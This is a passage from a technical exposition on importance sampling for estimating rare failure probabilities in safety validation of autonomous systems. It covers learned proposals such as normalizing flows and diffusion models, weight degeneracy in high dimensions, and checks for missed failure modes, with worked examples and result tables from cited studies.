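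Such a flow has a positive density everywhere, so it meets the covering condition. But it can only stretch and bend a normal distribution and cannot split it in two. If the failures form two separate regions, a single flow leaves a thin bridge of wasted samples between them.

### Training a flow toward the zero-variance proposal

Training can use the same weighted fit as the cross-entropy method, with θ now standing for the network's parameters. This fit has no closed-form solution, so training improves θ in many small gradient steps.

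Some methods also use the reverse divergence, which averages log(q_θ(x)/q*(x)) over draws from q_θ instead of q*. Minimizing it improves the fit where the flow already produces samples, but it hardly penalizes a missing failure mode. In the example with failures above 4 and below −4.2, the first mode holds 70% of the failure probability. A proposal that matches this mode exactly has a reverse divergence of only log(1/0.7) = 0.36, while the ordinary divergence is infinite. Every sampled run would be a failure with weight 0.7μ, so the estimate would be 30% too low even though its computed relative error would be zero. Minimizing the ordinary divergence prevents this only if the training samples include some failures below −4.2.

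*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* combines both divergences. It passes several normal distributions through one shared flow and adds a term that pushes them apart. Early in training, 30% to 50% of the samples come from a broad, heavy-tailed distribution, which may reach failures that the flow misses. *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* (2023) instead trains the flow on a series of nested events that ends with the failure itself, similar to the intermediate thresholds of the cross-entropy method.

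The repulsive mixture worked well on a formula with 300 inputs and a failure probability of 3.71 × 10⁻⁷. Its estimates varied by 13% between repetitions, using 72,000 evaluations each, of which 70,000 went into training. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 160 million. The results were less reassuring for a problem with two standard normal inputs that fails when |x₁x₂| ≥ 10, which gives four separate failure regions:

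| Samples per training step | Typical error, two components | Typical error, four components |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 49% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 42% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 1.4% |

With two components, the proposal probably missed two of the four regions, which would make the estimate 50% too low. Using twenty times as many samples made little difference, so the analyst still has to choose enough components.

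### Searching in a flow's latent space

The space of z is called the flow's *latent space*. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) fitted a flow to the outcomes of between 100,000 and a million ordinary simulation runs. An irregular cloud of outcomes then corresponds to a round normal cloud of z, which is easier to search. They ran the cross-entropy method on z and, for comparison, on the outcomes. In latent space, the weight is a ratio of two densities of z, because the determinant appears in both p and q and cancels.

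| System | Failure probability | Error, original space | Error, latent space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0.72% | −92% | +46% |
| Racing car in a bend | 0.62% | −96% | −4% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 0.43% | −100% | −61% |

The F-16 estimate was still 61% too low, and this error varied by only about 0.1 percentage points across 20 repetitions, so more samples would not correct it. The weights use the flow's approximation of the nominal distribution, and the method counts an outcome as a failure if it lies inside an ellipsoid drawn around known failures, without running the simulator again. Either approximation can bias the estimate.

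Counting the failures in the training runs would have been better for these three systems. The million runs for the F-16 contain about 4,300 failures, and counting them gives an estimate with a relative error of 1.5%. Kruse and colleagues see an advantage in the flow when the definition of failure changes but the nominal distribution does not, because the same flow can be reused.

### Diffusion models and scenario generators

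A *diffusion model* starts from pure noise and removes a little of it in each of K steps. It can represent very complicated distributions, and the failures it generates are often realistic. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) trained one on progressively worse runs of five systems. For an F-16 with 1,200 sensor errors per run, 69% of the generated runs hit the ground, compared with 0.011% under the nominal distribution. Their *coverage*, the share of a set of real failures that had a generated run close by, was 98%. The cross-entropy method with two normal components reached 34%, and it produced no failures on a simulated lunar lander.

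*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a car at an intersection. When the other vehicle came from the south, 707 million plain Monte Carlo runs produced 1,028 collisions. A Gaussian proposal fitted by the cross-entropy method produced none, while 21% of the diffusion model's runs ended in a collision. When the other vehicle came from the west, however, the diffusion model covered only 43% of the real collisions, and the rest had no generated run nearby.

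Neither project used its model to estimate a failure probability. The model gives the density of a complete denoising path x_K, …, x₀ as a product of normal densities. The importance weights require the density of the final sample x₀, which is the integral of that product over every path that ends at x₀. This integral is generally too hard to compute exactly.

An analyst can instead weight the complete path:

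w = p(x₀) r(x₁, …, x_K | x₀)/q(x₀, …, x_K)

where r is the known density of the process that adds noise to a sample. The estimate is unbiased because r integrates to 1, but the weights also vary with the path, so they are less even than p(x₀)/q(x₀). With 1,200 disturbances and 100 denoising steps, the weight depends on about 120,000 random numbers. A simpler option is to treat the generated failures like those from a search and fit a flow or a normal mixture to them, at the cost of some accuracy in the fit.

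Generators of traffic scenarios also do not provide a density, so the analyst cannot weight the crashes they produce, even when those crashes look plausible. Wang and colleagues describe AdvDiffuser and DrivingGen, which learn from driving logs or video, and SAFE-SIM, which steers a chosen vehicle toward aggressive behaviour.

If the generator itself defines the nominal distribution, the analyst can treat its random noise as the input x. The noise has a known normal density, so the analyst can shift it toward failure and compute the weights exactly. The result is then the failure probability in the generator's traffic, which is only as realistic as the generator. (Language models avoid the problem because they give the exact probability of each text they generate.)

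### Proposals that depend on the current state

For a system that acts over time, the network can choose a distribution for each disturbance after observing the current state s. The ideal choice follows the rule that L'Ecuyer and colleagues give for moves between states, applied here to disturbances. Let p(x | s) be the nominal probability of disturbance x, h(s) again the probability of eventually failing from s, and h(s, x) that probability once x has occurred. Bayes' rule then gives

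q*(x | s) = P(x | s, failure) = p(x | s) P(failure | s, x)/P(failure | s)

= p(x | s) × h(s, x)/h(s)

These probabilities add up to 1 because h(s) is the average of h(s, x). The weight of a whole run is the product of h(s_t)/h(s_t, x_t) over its time steps. If the disturbances contain all the randomness, h(s_t, x_t) equals h(s_{t+1}). The product then simplifies to h(s₁) divided by the final value of h, which is 1 for a failure. If all runs start from the same state, each therefore has a weight of exactly μ.

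Suppose a gust pushes a car left or right with equal probability at each of 16 steps, and the car leaves its lane only if all 16 gusts push the same way. The failure probability is then μ = 2 × 2⁻¹⁶ = 3.05 × 10⁻⁵. The ideal proposal leaves the first gust at 50:50, because both directions are equally dangerous. After a push to the right, a second push to the right doubles the failure probability, so the proposal raises the probability of that second push from ½ to 1. Every run under this proposal fails, half on each side. A proposal that ignores the state and favours gusts to the right almost never produces a failure on the left, so its estimate is usually about half of μ.

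The network has to learn an approximation to q* from simulated runs. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adapts the cross-entropy method to do this. Its policy-gradient variant applies the weighted fit to every disturbance in a failing run, using a network that predicts each disturbance's distribution from the state. A second variant learns the failure probability and inserts it into the formula for q*. The paper tests both on a pendulum that a rule-based controller keeps upright against random torques, with μ = 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ and 50,000 runs per estimate. The table gives the average absolute error over ten trials.

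| Method | One proposal | Two proposals | Four proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 103% | n/a | n/a |
| Cross-entropy method, ignoring the state | 52% | 25% | 34% |
| Policy gradient | 51% | 10% | 14% |
| Learned failure probability | 56% | 30% | 34% |

The pendulum can fall left or right. A single normal proposal tended to learn only one side, even though the proposal depended on the state. The policy-gradient estimates were 51% too low on average. Two proposals could each learn one side. In early experiments, both variants failed when each time step had many disturbances.

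Delecki and colleagues, in their 2024 work on long sequences of decisions, changed the training. Their algorithm keeps a set of runs and draws a new candidate for each from the current proposal. It replaces the old run with probability w′/w, or always if this ratio exceeds 1, where w and w′ are the old and new importance weights multiplied by a smooth version of the failure indicator. The network then learns from the retained runs without weighting them, so a few large weights cannot dominate the fit. The average absolute errors, again from ten trials with 50,000 runs each, were:

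| System | Disturbances per run | μ | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car and pedestrian | 500 | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 1,200 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

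The reference value for the pendulum comes from ten million plain runs, which produced about 196 failures, so it has a relative error of 7%. The comparison therefore can't distinguish an error of 6% from a smaller one. The policy-gradient result of 47% is close to what Corso and colleagues found with one proposal, but their two-proposal version would have been a stronger baseline.

The aircraft system had the largest error, perhaps partly because the method still draws each encounter's random starting situation from the nominal distribution. Even with ideal disturbances, the weight is h(s₁), which varies from start to start. If only 1% of starting situations can lead to a collision, and the risk is the same for each of them, M/μ² is 100 and a 10% relative error takes 9,900 runs. The remedy is to adapt the distribution of starting situations as well.

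None of the four systems has a neural controller, but the importance weights would be just as valid for one because the controller's action probabilities appear in both p and q and cancel. If the controller has internal memory, the proposal works better when the state includes that memory. A controller that takes camera images as input is harder to test if the disturbances are changes to thousands of pixels, a problem the aircraft test avoided by assuming perfect perception. Related methods, such as dense reinforcement learning, train the traffic around an automated vehicle.

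### Checking a learned proposal

The main risk is that a network trained on the failures found so far concentrates on them. Its next samples then come from the same regions, and the training data contain even fewer failures from anywhere else. A flexible network can also fit narrow peaks around individual failures and leave gaps between them, where the weights are very large. Several checks are worth their cost:

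1. Hold back a fifth of the failures during training. If their average log-density under the proposal falls while that of the training failures rises, the network is memorizing, and training should stop.
2. Train several times from different random starts and with different numbers of components, then compare the failures and not just the estimates. On the pendulum, the single-proposal estimates differed by only about two percentage points between trials, yet all were about half the true value.
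3. Compute p(x)/q(x) for every failure found by any method, including searches and earlier training runs. Under the ideal proposal each would equal μ. A failure with a weight a thousand times the estimate lies in a region that the proposal almost never samples.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with an easier threshold, at which plain Monte Carlo can count failures, and compare the two estimates. A wrong density formula usually shows up here.
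5. Freeze the network before drawing the final sample, and include the training runs when comparing its cost with that of simpler methods.

Even if all of these agree, there may be a failure mode that no run has reached. Keeping a share of the nominal distribution in the final proposal at least limits the weights, but the analyst should mix whole runs, not individual time steps. If 10% of the runs use nominal disturbances throughout, no weight can exceed 10. If each disturbance separately has a 10% chance of being nominal, the limit for a run of 100 steps is 10¹⁰⁰.

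## Keeping the weights stable in high dimensions

The weight of a run is a product with one factor for each independent input or time step, which is why a limit of 10 per step became 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 steps. Small mismatches between p and q multiply in the same way and can leave nearly all the weight on a few samples (weight degeneracy), even if the proposal for each input seems adequate on its own.

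### How small mismatches multiply

Take the standard normal input that causes a failure above 4. With a proposal centred at 4, it needs about 450 draws for a 10% relative error. Now add d standard normal inputs that have no effect on the failure, and suppose the analyst samples them with variance v = 1.2 instead of 1 to explore a little more widely. For each of them, the mean squared weight is

∫ p(x)²/q(x) dx = v/√(2v − 1) = 1.014

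so together they multiply M/μ² by 1.014 to the power d.

| Extra inputs | Factor, variance 1.2 | Draws for 10% relative error, variance 1.2 | Factor, variance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 | 530 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 2,200 | 25 |
| 300 | 68 | 38,000 | 16,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 million | 720 million | 10¹⁴ |

Plain Monte Carlo needs 3.2 million draws regardless of the number of extra inputs. A variance that is too small is worse than one that is too large, and at 0.5 or below the factor is infinite even for a single input.

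The extra inputs' combined weight has mean 1 under q. But with 1,000 extra inputs, half of the draws have a combined weight below 0.00016, and rare draws with very large weights bring the mean up to 1. Most experiments of ordinary size miss these rare draws and so underestimate μ.

Time steps behave the same way. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard with probability 0.01 at each step, and the proposal raises this to 0.05 throughout the run. A step at which braking has no bearing on the crash contributes a factor of 0.01²/0.05 + 0.99²/0.95 = 1.034, and 100 such steps contribute 27. (Text from a language model has one factor per token, so long outputs have this problem too.)

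### Errors from fitting the proposal

An analyst who leaves every irrelevant input at its nominal distribution avoids these factors. The cross-entropy method doesn't do this automatically, and in the example with 100 irrelevant inputs, errors in the fitted means increased the number of draws needed. Fitting the means of d inputs to k equally weighted runs multiplies the mean squared weight by roughly exp(d/k). For 1,000 inputs, the factor is about 2.7 with 1,000 runs, 150 with 200 runs and more than 20,000 with 100 runs. When the runs have unequal weights, k is closer to their effective sample size than to their number.

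Fitting the variances and correlations as well is much harder. A covariance matrix for d inputs contains d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers, or 5,050 for 100 inputs. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the smallest variance in a matrix fitted to k equally weighted runs is roughly (1 − √(d/k))². With 100 inputs and 1,000 runs, this is just under 0.5, so the mean squared weight is infinite. Staying above 0.5 takes about 12 runs per input. Driving scenarios easily have enough inputs for this to matter, and O'Kelly and colleagues' highway study had roughly 500.

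### Where the samples lie

The density of a standard normal distribution is highest at the origin, but with many inputs almost none of the probability is near it. A point with 1,000 standard normal inputs lies 31.6 from the origin on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Most of the probability is therefore in a region that *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* (Alibrandi, Alani and Koh, 2015) describes as a very thin shell. Raising each input's variance from 1 to 1.2 moves the shell out to 34.6. About one draw in 25,000 from this wider distribution is closer to the origin than the median nominal draw.

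The design point is at a distance of 4 from the origin, far inside the shell, in a region where practically no samples fall. For a straight boundary at u₁ = 4, a typical failure is 31.9 from the origin and 82 degrees away from the direction of the design point. A proposal centred on the design point still works if it keeps unit variance in every direction. It then changes only the distribution of u₁, so the weight depends only on u₁ and 450 draws are enough for any number of inputs. This agrees with the main finding of *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* (Au and Beck, 2002) that design-point proposals remain usable as long as their covariance matrix stays close to the identity.

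Au and Beck also concluded that proposals built from random preliminary samples generally do not work with many inputs. Suppose a system has 1,000 inputs, and the analyst centres a normal proposal on one failure found by a search. The irrelevant inputs of that failure have random values with a combined length of about 31.6. Shifting the proposal by that much multiplies the mean squared weight by about exp(1,000). Adding normal densities centred on other failures hardly helps, because two typical failures are about 45 apart, and a density centred on one places almost no probability near another.

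With a curved boundary, the design point itself can mislead. Suppose the driving program crashes when

u₁ ≥ 4 − 0.002 × (u₂² + … + u₁₀₀₁²)

The nearest failure is still at a distance of 4, and the boundary is almost flat there. But the sum of 1,000 squares is close to 1,000 in nearly every run, so the car crashes whenever u₁ exceeds about 2. The true failure probability is 2.3%, while the first-order estimate is 0.003% and Breitung's curvature correction gives 10%. Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008) use similar geometric arguments in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems* to question the importance of the design point for strongly nonlinear problems.

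### How many samples a mismatch requires

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that about exp(D) samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, where D is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence between q* and the proposal. Their result holds in a fairly general setting, not only for the sums of independent terms that Choi and Glynn studied. The divergences of independent inputs add, so the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of slightly mismatched inputs.

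In the variance example, each extra input adds 0.0078 to D. If the proposal for the input that causes the failure is ideal, 1,000 extra inputs give D = 7.8 and exp(D) = 2,500. Their mean squared weight, M, is far higher, at 1.3 million, because a small share of the failures has very large weights, and these affect M much more than D. For averages of bounded functions, *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) treats a sample size well above M as a guarantee of accuracy. A smaller sample may still be adequate. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that the average absolute error can be moderate even when the mean squared error is infinite.

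The value exp(D) is only a rough scale, though. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, derive the exact condition for the estimate to converge to μ as failures get rarer or the number of inputs grows. The sample size must become large compared with q*(x)/q(x) = w(x)/μ for practically every failure x drawn from q*, so a growing number of failing runs does not by itself guarantee convergence.

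With the 1,000 extra inputs, the ratio q*(x)/q(x) has a median of about 2,600, but it exceeds 100,000 for failures that account for 16% of the failure probability. An experiment with 100,000 draws, which is forty times exp(D), has at least an 85% chance of drawing none of those failures. Experiments that draw none of them give estimates that are 16% too low on average.

### Changing only the directions that matter

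The most effective remedy is to change the sampling distribution along as few inputs, or directions in the input space, as possible. This assumes that a few directions determine the failure and that the analyst can find them. El Masri and colleagues describe an earlier method that finds them using gradients of the performance function, so it works only for smooth functions whose gradients are practical to compute.

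The direction has to be accurate, especially for rarer failures. For a straight boundary, the formulas of Beh and colleagues imply that an error of angle α multiplies exp(D) by exp(½m² sin²α), where m is the average distance of the failures along the correct direction. This assumes unit variance and the best shift for the mistaken direction. An error of 20 degrees multiplies exp(D) by 2.8 for a boundary at 4 and by 47 for one at 8.

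El Masri and colleagues avoid gradients by fitting the variance along a single line. In each round of the cross-entropy method, their version does the following:

1. Fit the mean to the weighted runs as usual.
2. Project the runs onto the line from the origin through that mean, and compute their weighted variance along it.
3. Use this variance along the line and a variance of 1 in all perpendicular directions.

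For 300 inputs, this requires fitting 301 numbers instead of 45,450, and it needs no extra simulation. The test used a straight boundary with μ = 1.35 × 10⁻³, about 8,000 runs per estimate, and 100 repetitions. The table shows typical errors relative to μ.

| Inputs | Full covariance matrix | Separate variance for each input | Variance along one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
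| 100 | did not converge | 7.4% | 4.4% |
| 300 | did not converge | 27.6% | 12.6% |

With 30 inputs, the full version fitted 495 numbers to 100 runs in each round, and its covariance matrix collapsed toward zero. El Masri and colleagues could not fully explain the collapse theoretically. A later paper, *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (2025), studies such estimates.

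The new method's advantage over plain Monte Carlo is smaller. Plain Monte Carlo with 8,000 runs would have an error of about 30% here, so at 300 inputs the new method needs about a sixth as many runs for the same error. The saving is much larger when failures are rarer. On a portfolio-loss problem with 250 loans and μ = 10⁻⁵, the new method's error was 60%, while plain Monte Carlo's would be about 350% with the same number of runs.

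The method assumes a single failure mode. With two modes on opposite sides, the fitted mean can be close to zero, so the direction of the line isn't useful. The method also assumes that the failures are narrowest along the mean. When the failure region was a parabola narrow in a perpendicular direction, the error at 300 inputs was 88%, worse than the roughly 65% that plain Monte Carlo would have. Combining the projection with the smooth failure indicator of the improved cross-entropy method reduced the error to 29%. For a much narrower parabola, neither the projected cross-entropy method nor the unprojected versions converged.

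The fitted variance also brings back the earlier problem of an infinite mean squared weight. For a straight boundary at 3, the best fit along the line has a variance of about 0.07, far below the 0.5 needed to keep the mean squared weight finite. Beh and colleagues prove that exp(D) for this fit approaches about 1.5 as the failure becomes rarer, so even a modest sample usually gives a reasonable estimate. But they conjecture that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster once there are enough samples for both methods to work. The earlier remedy, a lower limit of about 0.8 on the standard deviation, works along this line too.

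### Sampling directions on the shell

Another option is to write each point as a distance from the origin times a direction. Under the nominal distribution, the two are independent and all directions are equally likely. The analyst can change only the distribution of directions, which keeps every sample on the correct shell.

The usual family for this is the *von Mises-Fisher distribution*, whose density is proportional to exp(κ a·ν), where a is the sampled direction, ν is the preferred direction, and κ controls how strongly samples concentrate around ν. With 1,000 inputs and κ = 126, a sampled input's component along ν averages about 4, so for a straight boundary the proposal behaves almost like the normal centred at the design point. Most samples are still more than 80 degrees from ν, so the concentration is weak.

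A mixture can have one preferred direction per failure mode, and each component has only about d parameters. This approach assumes that failures cluster around a few directions and that distance matters little, though a variant also fits the distance. El Masri and colleagues consider these mixtures well suited to problems with several failure modes but note that they require many samples. *Relaxation-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* also samples on spheres and demonstrates its methods on examples including a structure with 1,000 random inputs.

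### Restricting the proposal or simplifying the scenario

In a driving simulation with 300 inputs, three for each of 100 time steps, neighbouring steps can share parameters. If each kind of disturbance has one adjustable mean per block of ten steps, the fit has 30 means instead of 300. With 100 equally weighted runs per fit, the error factor exp(d/k) falls from 20 to about 1.3, because errors in a shared mean average out over its block. This assumes that crash-causing disturbances last for much of a block. If they don't, the estimate needs more draws but remains unbiased, because the simulator still draws all 300 inputs at random.

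A more drastic simplification is to describe the braking of the car ahead by its start, strength and duration instead of by 100 separate accelerations. Three inputs are few enough to keep the weights stable, but the change also alters μ. If the driving program crashes when the car ahead brakes, releases and brakes again, that crash has probability zero in the simplified scenario, and no diagnostic computed from the weights can reveal the omission.

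*Multiscale Structural Reliability Analysis in High Dimensions with Tensor Trains* (Tyagi, de Beer and colleagues, 2026) describes random variation in a composite plate's material by a series with 12, 30, 60 or 150 coefficients. It approximates the ideal proposal by a *tensor train*, a product of small matrices with one matrix per coefficient. The method assumes that matrices of moderate size can capture how the coefficients interact.

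| Coefficients | Estimated failure probability | Variation across three runs | Simulations to build the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.59% | 1.7% | 311,000 |
| 30 | 0.015% | 10.8% | 3.1 million |
| 60 | 0.065% | 5.7% | 6.2 million |
| 150 | 6.1% | 11.9% | 27.6 million |

The estimates are fairly repeatable for each number of coefficients, but the largest is about 400 times the smallest. Tyagi and colleagues suggest that the added coefficients introduce finer variation in the material, which can raise or lower the stress around the plate's central hole. An analyst who stopped at 30 coefficients would have had a repeatable estimate, but for a much safer plate. Only the 12-coefficient estimate was checked against an independent reference value, which was 0.61%. The proposals also took a lot of computation, partly because the failure probability was conditional on strain measurements,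 which makes direct sampling difficult.

Katafygiotis and Zuev conclude that for general nonlinear problems with many inputs, choosing a fixed proposal is "practically impossible". Multilevel splitting is usually the better choice when the analyst can't find a few important directions and larger fitting samples still leave a tiny effective sample size. It estimates the failure probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities, without using importance weights.

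## Finding out whether a failure mode has been missed

A proposal can have stable weights and still miss a whole failure mode, as the normal centred at 4 did when the car also crashed at −4.2 and below.

### Half the true value, with a relative error of 2%

Suppose a car leaves its lane when a standard normal steering error is above 4 or below −4. The failure probability is μ = 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, half from each side. An analyst who knows only about the failures above 4 centres a normal proposal there and makes 10,000 runs. About 5,000 of them fail, the estimate is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the computed relative error is 2.1%. The car's failure probability appears to be well below a release limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but it is above it.

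The estimator is still unbiased, because the proposal's density is positive everywhere. A draw falls below −4 with probability 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, since −4 is eight standard deviations from the proposal's centre. The average weight of such a draw is 5.1 × 10¹⁰, and the product of the two numbers is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, the missing half of μ. But only about one experiment in 160 billion contains such a draw, and its estimate of μ is about 5 million. The other experiments give about half the true value, and more runs only bring the estimate closer to that half. Checks computed from the weights don't reveal the error, because they use only the runs that occurred.

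The true value of M/μ² is 1.1 × 10¹⁵, so reducing the actual relative error to 10% would take about 10¹⁷ runs, compared with 1.6 million for plain Monte Carlo.

Arief and colleagues prove a general version in which failures lie above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred at γ. M/μ² grows exponentially in γ. But if the number of runs grows only polynomially in γ, the estimate settles at the probability of failures above γ alone, and the computed error stays small.

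The limit of 3 comes from the lower side's contribution to M, which is exp(γ²) P(Z > (k − 1)γ) for a standard normal Z. At k = 3, this equals the upper side's contribution. With γ = 4, for example, failures below −12 have a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻³³ but would add as much to M as all the failures above 4, so the variance is a poor guide to which modes matter.

Glasserman and Wang had published examples of this kind in *Counterexamples in Importance Sampling for Large Deviations Probabilities* (1997). In one that Bai and colleagues retell, each of m independent terms is a normal variable (mean 1.5, variance 1) minus an exponential variable (mean 1). The rare event is that the sum of the terms is above 1.5m or below −1.5m. The upper side is more likely, so the tilt based on large deviations theory is toward that side. As m increases, the variance of the resulting estimator grows without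 limit, even though the probability shrinks to zero. Estimating each side with its own tilt and adding the two results restores logarithmic efficiency.

### What a defensive mixture can do

A *defensive mixture*, which Hesterberg proposed in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (1995), keeps a fixed share α of the nominal distribution in the proposal:

q(x) = αp(x) + (1 − α)q₁(x)

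Here q₁ is the proposal the analyst would otherwise have used. Because q is at least αp everywhere, no weight can exceed 1/α. M is then at most μ/α, so the estimate needs at most about 1/α times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling* (Owen and Zhou, 2000) adds control variates, quantities with known averages that help correct the estimate. With the best correction, the variance is at most the variance from sampling any one component alone, divided by that component's share of the mixture.

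With α = 0.1 in the steering example, about 1,000 of the 10,000 runs come from the nominal distribution, and the chance that any of them falls below −4 is 3%. In the other 97% of experiments, the estimate is again about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a computed relative error of 2.3%. If one run does fall below −4, it has a weight of 10 and adds 10/10,000 = 0.001 to the estimate, which raises it to about 16 times the true value.

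A hit is still useful because the computed relative error jumps to nearly 100%, and the analyst can replay the run and see that the car also fails on the other side. But it takes about 950,000 runs to have a 95% chance of a hit. Raising the nominal share to 50% increases the chance of a hit in 10,000 runs to only 15%.

| Proposal | Typical estimate from 10,000 runs | M/μ² | Runs for a true 10% relative error |
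|---|---|---|---|
| Normal at 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 90% normal at 4, 10% nominal | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 79,000 | 7.9 million |
| 90% normal at 4, 10% normal at 0 with standard deviation 3 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 106 | 10,500 |
| 50% normal at 4, 50% normal at −4 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 | 450 |

### Looking for the other modes

Once the analyst knows both modes, the mixture in the last row is enough, and its shares need not be exact. A split of 90% and 10% takes about 1,400 runs instead of 450. If the analyst gives half the proposal to a suspected mode that does not exist, a one-sided problem takes about 1,000 runs. It is therefore usually worth including suspected modes, unless there are dozens of them.

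The third row uses broad exploration. About 9% of draws from the wide component fall below −4, so 10,000 runs contain about 90 of them. This works well with one input. With 1,000 inputs, tripling every standard deviation moves the samples so far out that the resulting failures may have little to do with those on the road. The analyst can instead widen a few inputs at a time, use these runs only to locate modes, and then draw a fresh sample from a proposal fitted to those modes.

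Starting the search from several points also helps, but here too the analyst has to compare the failures. If one run of the cross-entropy method starts from a normal proposal with mean 3 and another from one with mean −3, the means end at 4.23 and −4.23. Both runs give an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a small relative error. Each has found a different half of the failures, so their agreement does not confirm the estimate.

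The number of restarts needed to find a mode depends on how easily the search reaches it. If each restart has a 10% chance of reaching a mode, 29 restarts give a 95% chance of finding it. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough chance that the next restart will find a new mode. If 3 of the modes found in 50 restarts turned up only once, that chance is about 3/50, or 6%. This estimate does not measure how probable the new mode is on the road, which may be much higher or lower.

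Clustering the failures shows how many components the mixture needs. Clustering by the distance between runs works badly when there are many inputs. If the steering example had 1,000 more inputs that were irrelevant, two failures on the same side would be about 44.7 apart and two on opposite sides about 45.5, with random variation of about 1. Clustering on a few features of the crash, such as which side the car left the lane on, easily separates the two groups. However, clustering can only group failures that a search has already found.

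### Comparing with an independent method

Plain Monte Carlo isn't biased toward any failure mode, so it is a good check when μ is not too small. In the steering example, 95,000 plain runs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure below −4. A single such failure is enough to reject the original proposal, because its importance weight under that proposal would be more than ten billion. The location of a failure is much more informative here than the total number of failures.

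The earlier limit for runs without a failure also applies to missed modes. If N plain runs contain no failure outside the known modes, the missed modes have a combined probability below about 3/N, with 95% confidence.

The easier-threshold check suggested for learned proposals takes less computation. If failure began at 2 in either direction, 10,000 plain runs would contain about 455 failures, roughly half on each side. However, the check can miss a mode that accounts for few failures at the easier threshold but most of them at the real one.

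Multilevel splitting can also serve as a comparison, but it too can miss modes. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested several methods on a formula with two inputs and two dominating points, with probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal proposal gave estimates about 50% too low, even though its estimated relative error was usually below 5%. Splitting was 30% to 40% too low. An analyst with only these two results might have been reassured by their rough agreement. The cross-entropy method with a mixture of two normals was accurate.

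When the estimates from two methods differ by more than their stated errors, the analyst should first look for a failure mode that the method with the lower estimate missed. The higher estimate can also be wrong, since a single heavily weighted run can inflate it.

### Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation

Arief and colleagues avoid low estimates with the upper-bound method mentioned earlier, which works as follows:

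1. Simulate a first batch of runs with any method that produces many failures, such as the cross-entropy method, and label each run as safe or failed.
2. Draw a box from the origin to each safe run. Everything in a box is milder than a safe run, so the method counts it as safe.
3. Train a neural network to separate failed runs from safe ones, then shift its decision threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes. The rest is an *outer approximation*, a region that contains every failure and some safe encounters too.
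4. Find all the dominating points of this region by mixed-integer programming.
5. Sample from an equal mixture of normals at those points, and compute the weighted fraction of draws that fall in the outer approximation.

The last step needs only the network, so it uses no further simulation. An inner approximation built from the failed runs gives a lower bound in the same way.

Suppose failure occurs only above 4, and the most extreme safe run is at 3.8. The smallest region the method can use then starts at 3.8 and has probability 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 2.3 times μ. Safe runs closer to 4 would tighten the bound.

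The network is necessary because the boxes alone have a jagged boundary with many unnecessary dominating points. In the two-input illustration, the boxes had 64 dominating points and the network's region had 2.

The guarantee assumes that more extreme encounters are at least as dangerous, and it also requires the analyst to know which direction is dangerous for each input. The published procedure looks for failures only where all inputs are positive, so in the steering example it would ignore failures below −4. If the analyst extended it to both sides but had no safe runs on the negative side, the bound would be at least 0.5, which is useless for a release decision but not falsely reassuring. With 15 inputs, the analyst would have to cover 32,768 combinations of signs.

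In the test with two inputs, the upper and lower bounds always enclosed the true value. Arief and colleagues also report three larger tests:

- With five inputs and failure everywhere outside a sphere, there are infinitely many dominating points. The probability was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. Cross-entropy mixtures of 25, 50 and 75 normals all gave estimates that were too low, with small computed errors. The new method gave valid upper bounds, using between 49 and 153 points.
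- For a random walk of ten steps, the upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true value.
- In a car-following simulation, the lead driver made 15 random changes of acceleration in 60 seconds. The network's region had 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the boxes alone. Plain Monte Carlo produced no crash in 10,000 runs.

The true value in the car-following test was unknown, so nobody can tell how tight the bound was. The evidence there for the central assumption was limited to plots that varied two inputs at a time, drawn from the first 5 of the 15.

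### Deep Importance Sampling

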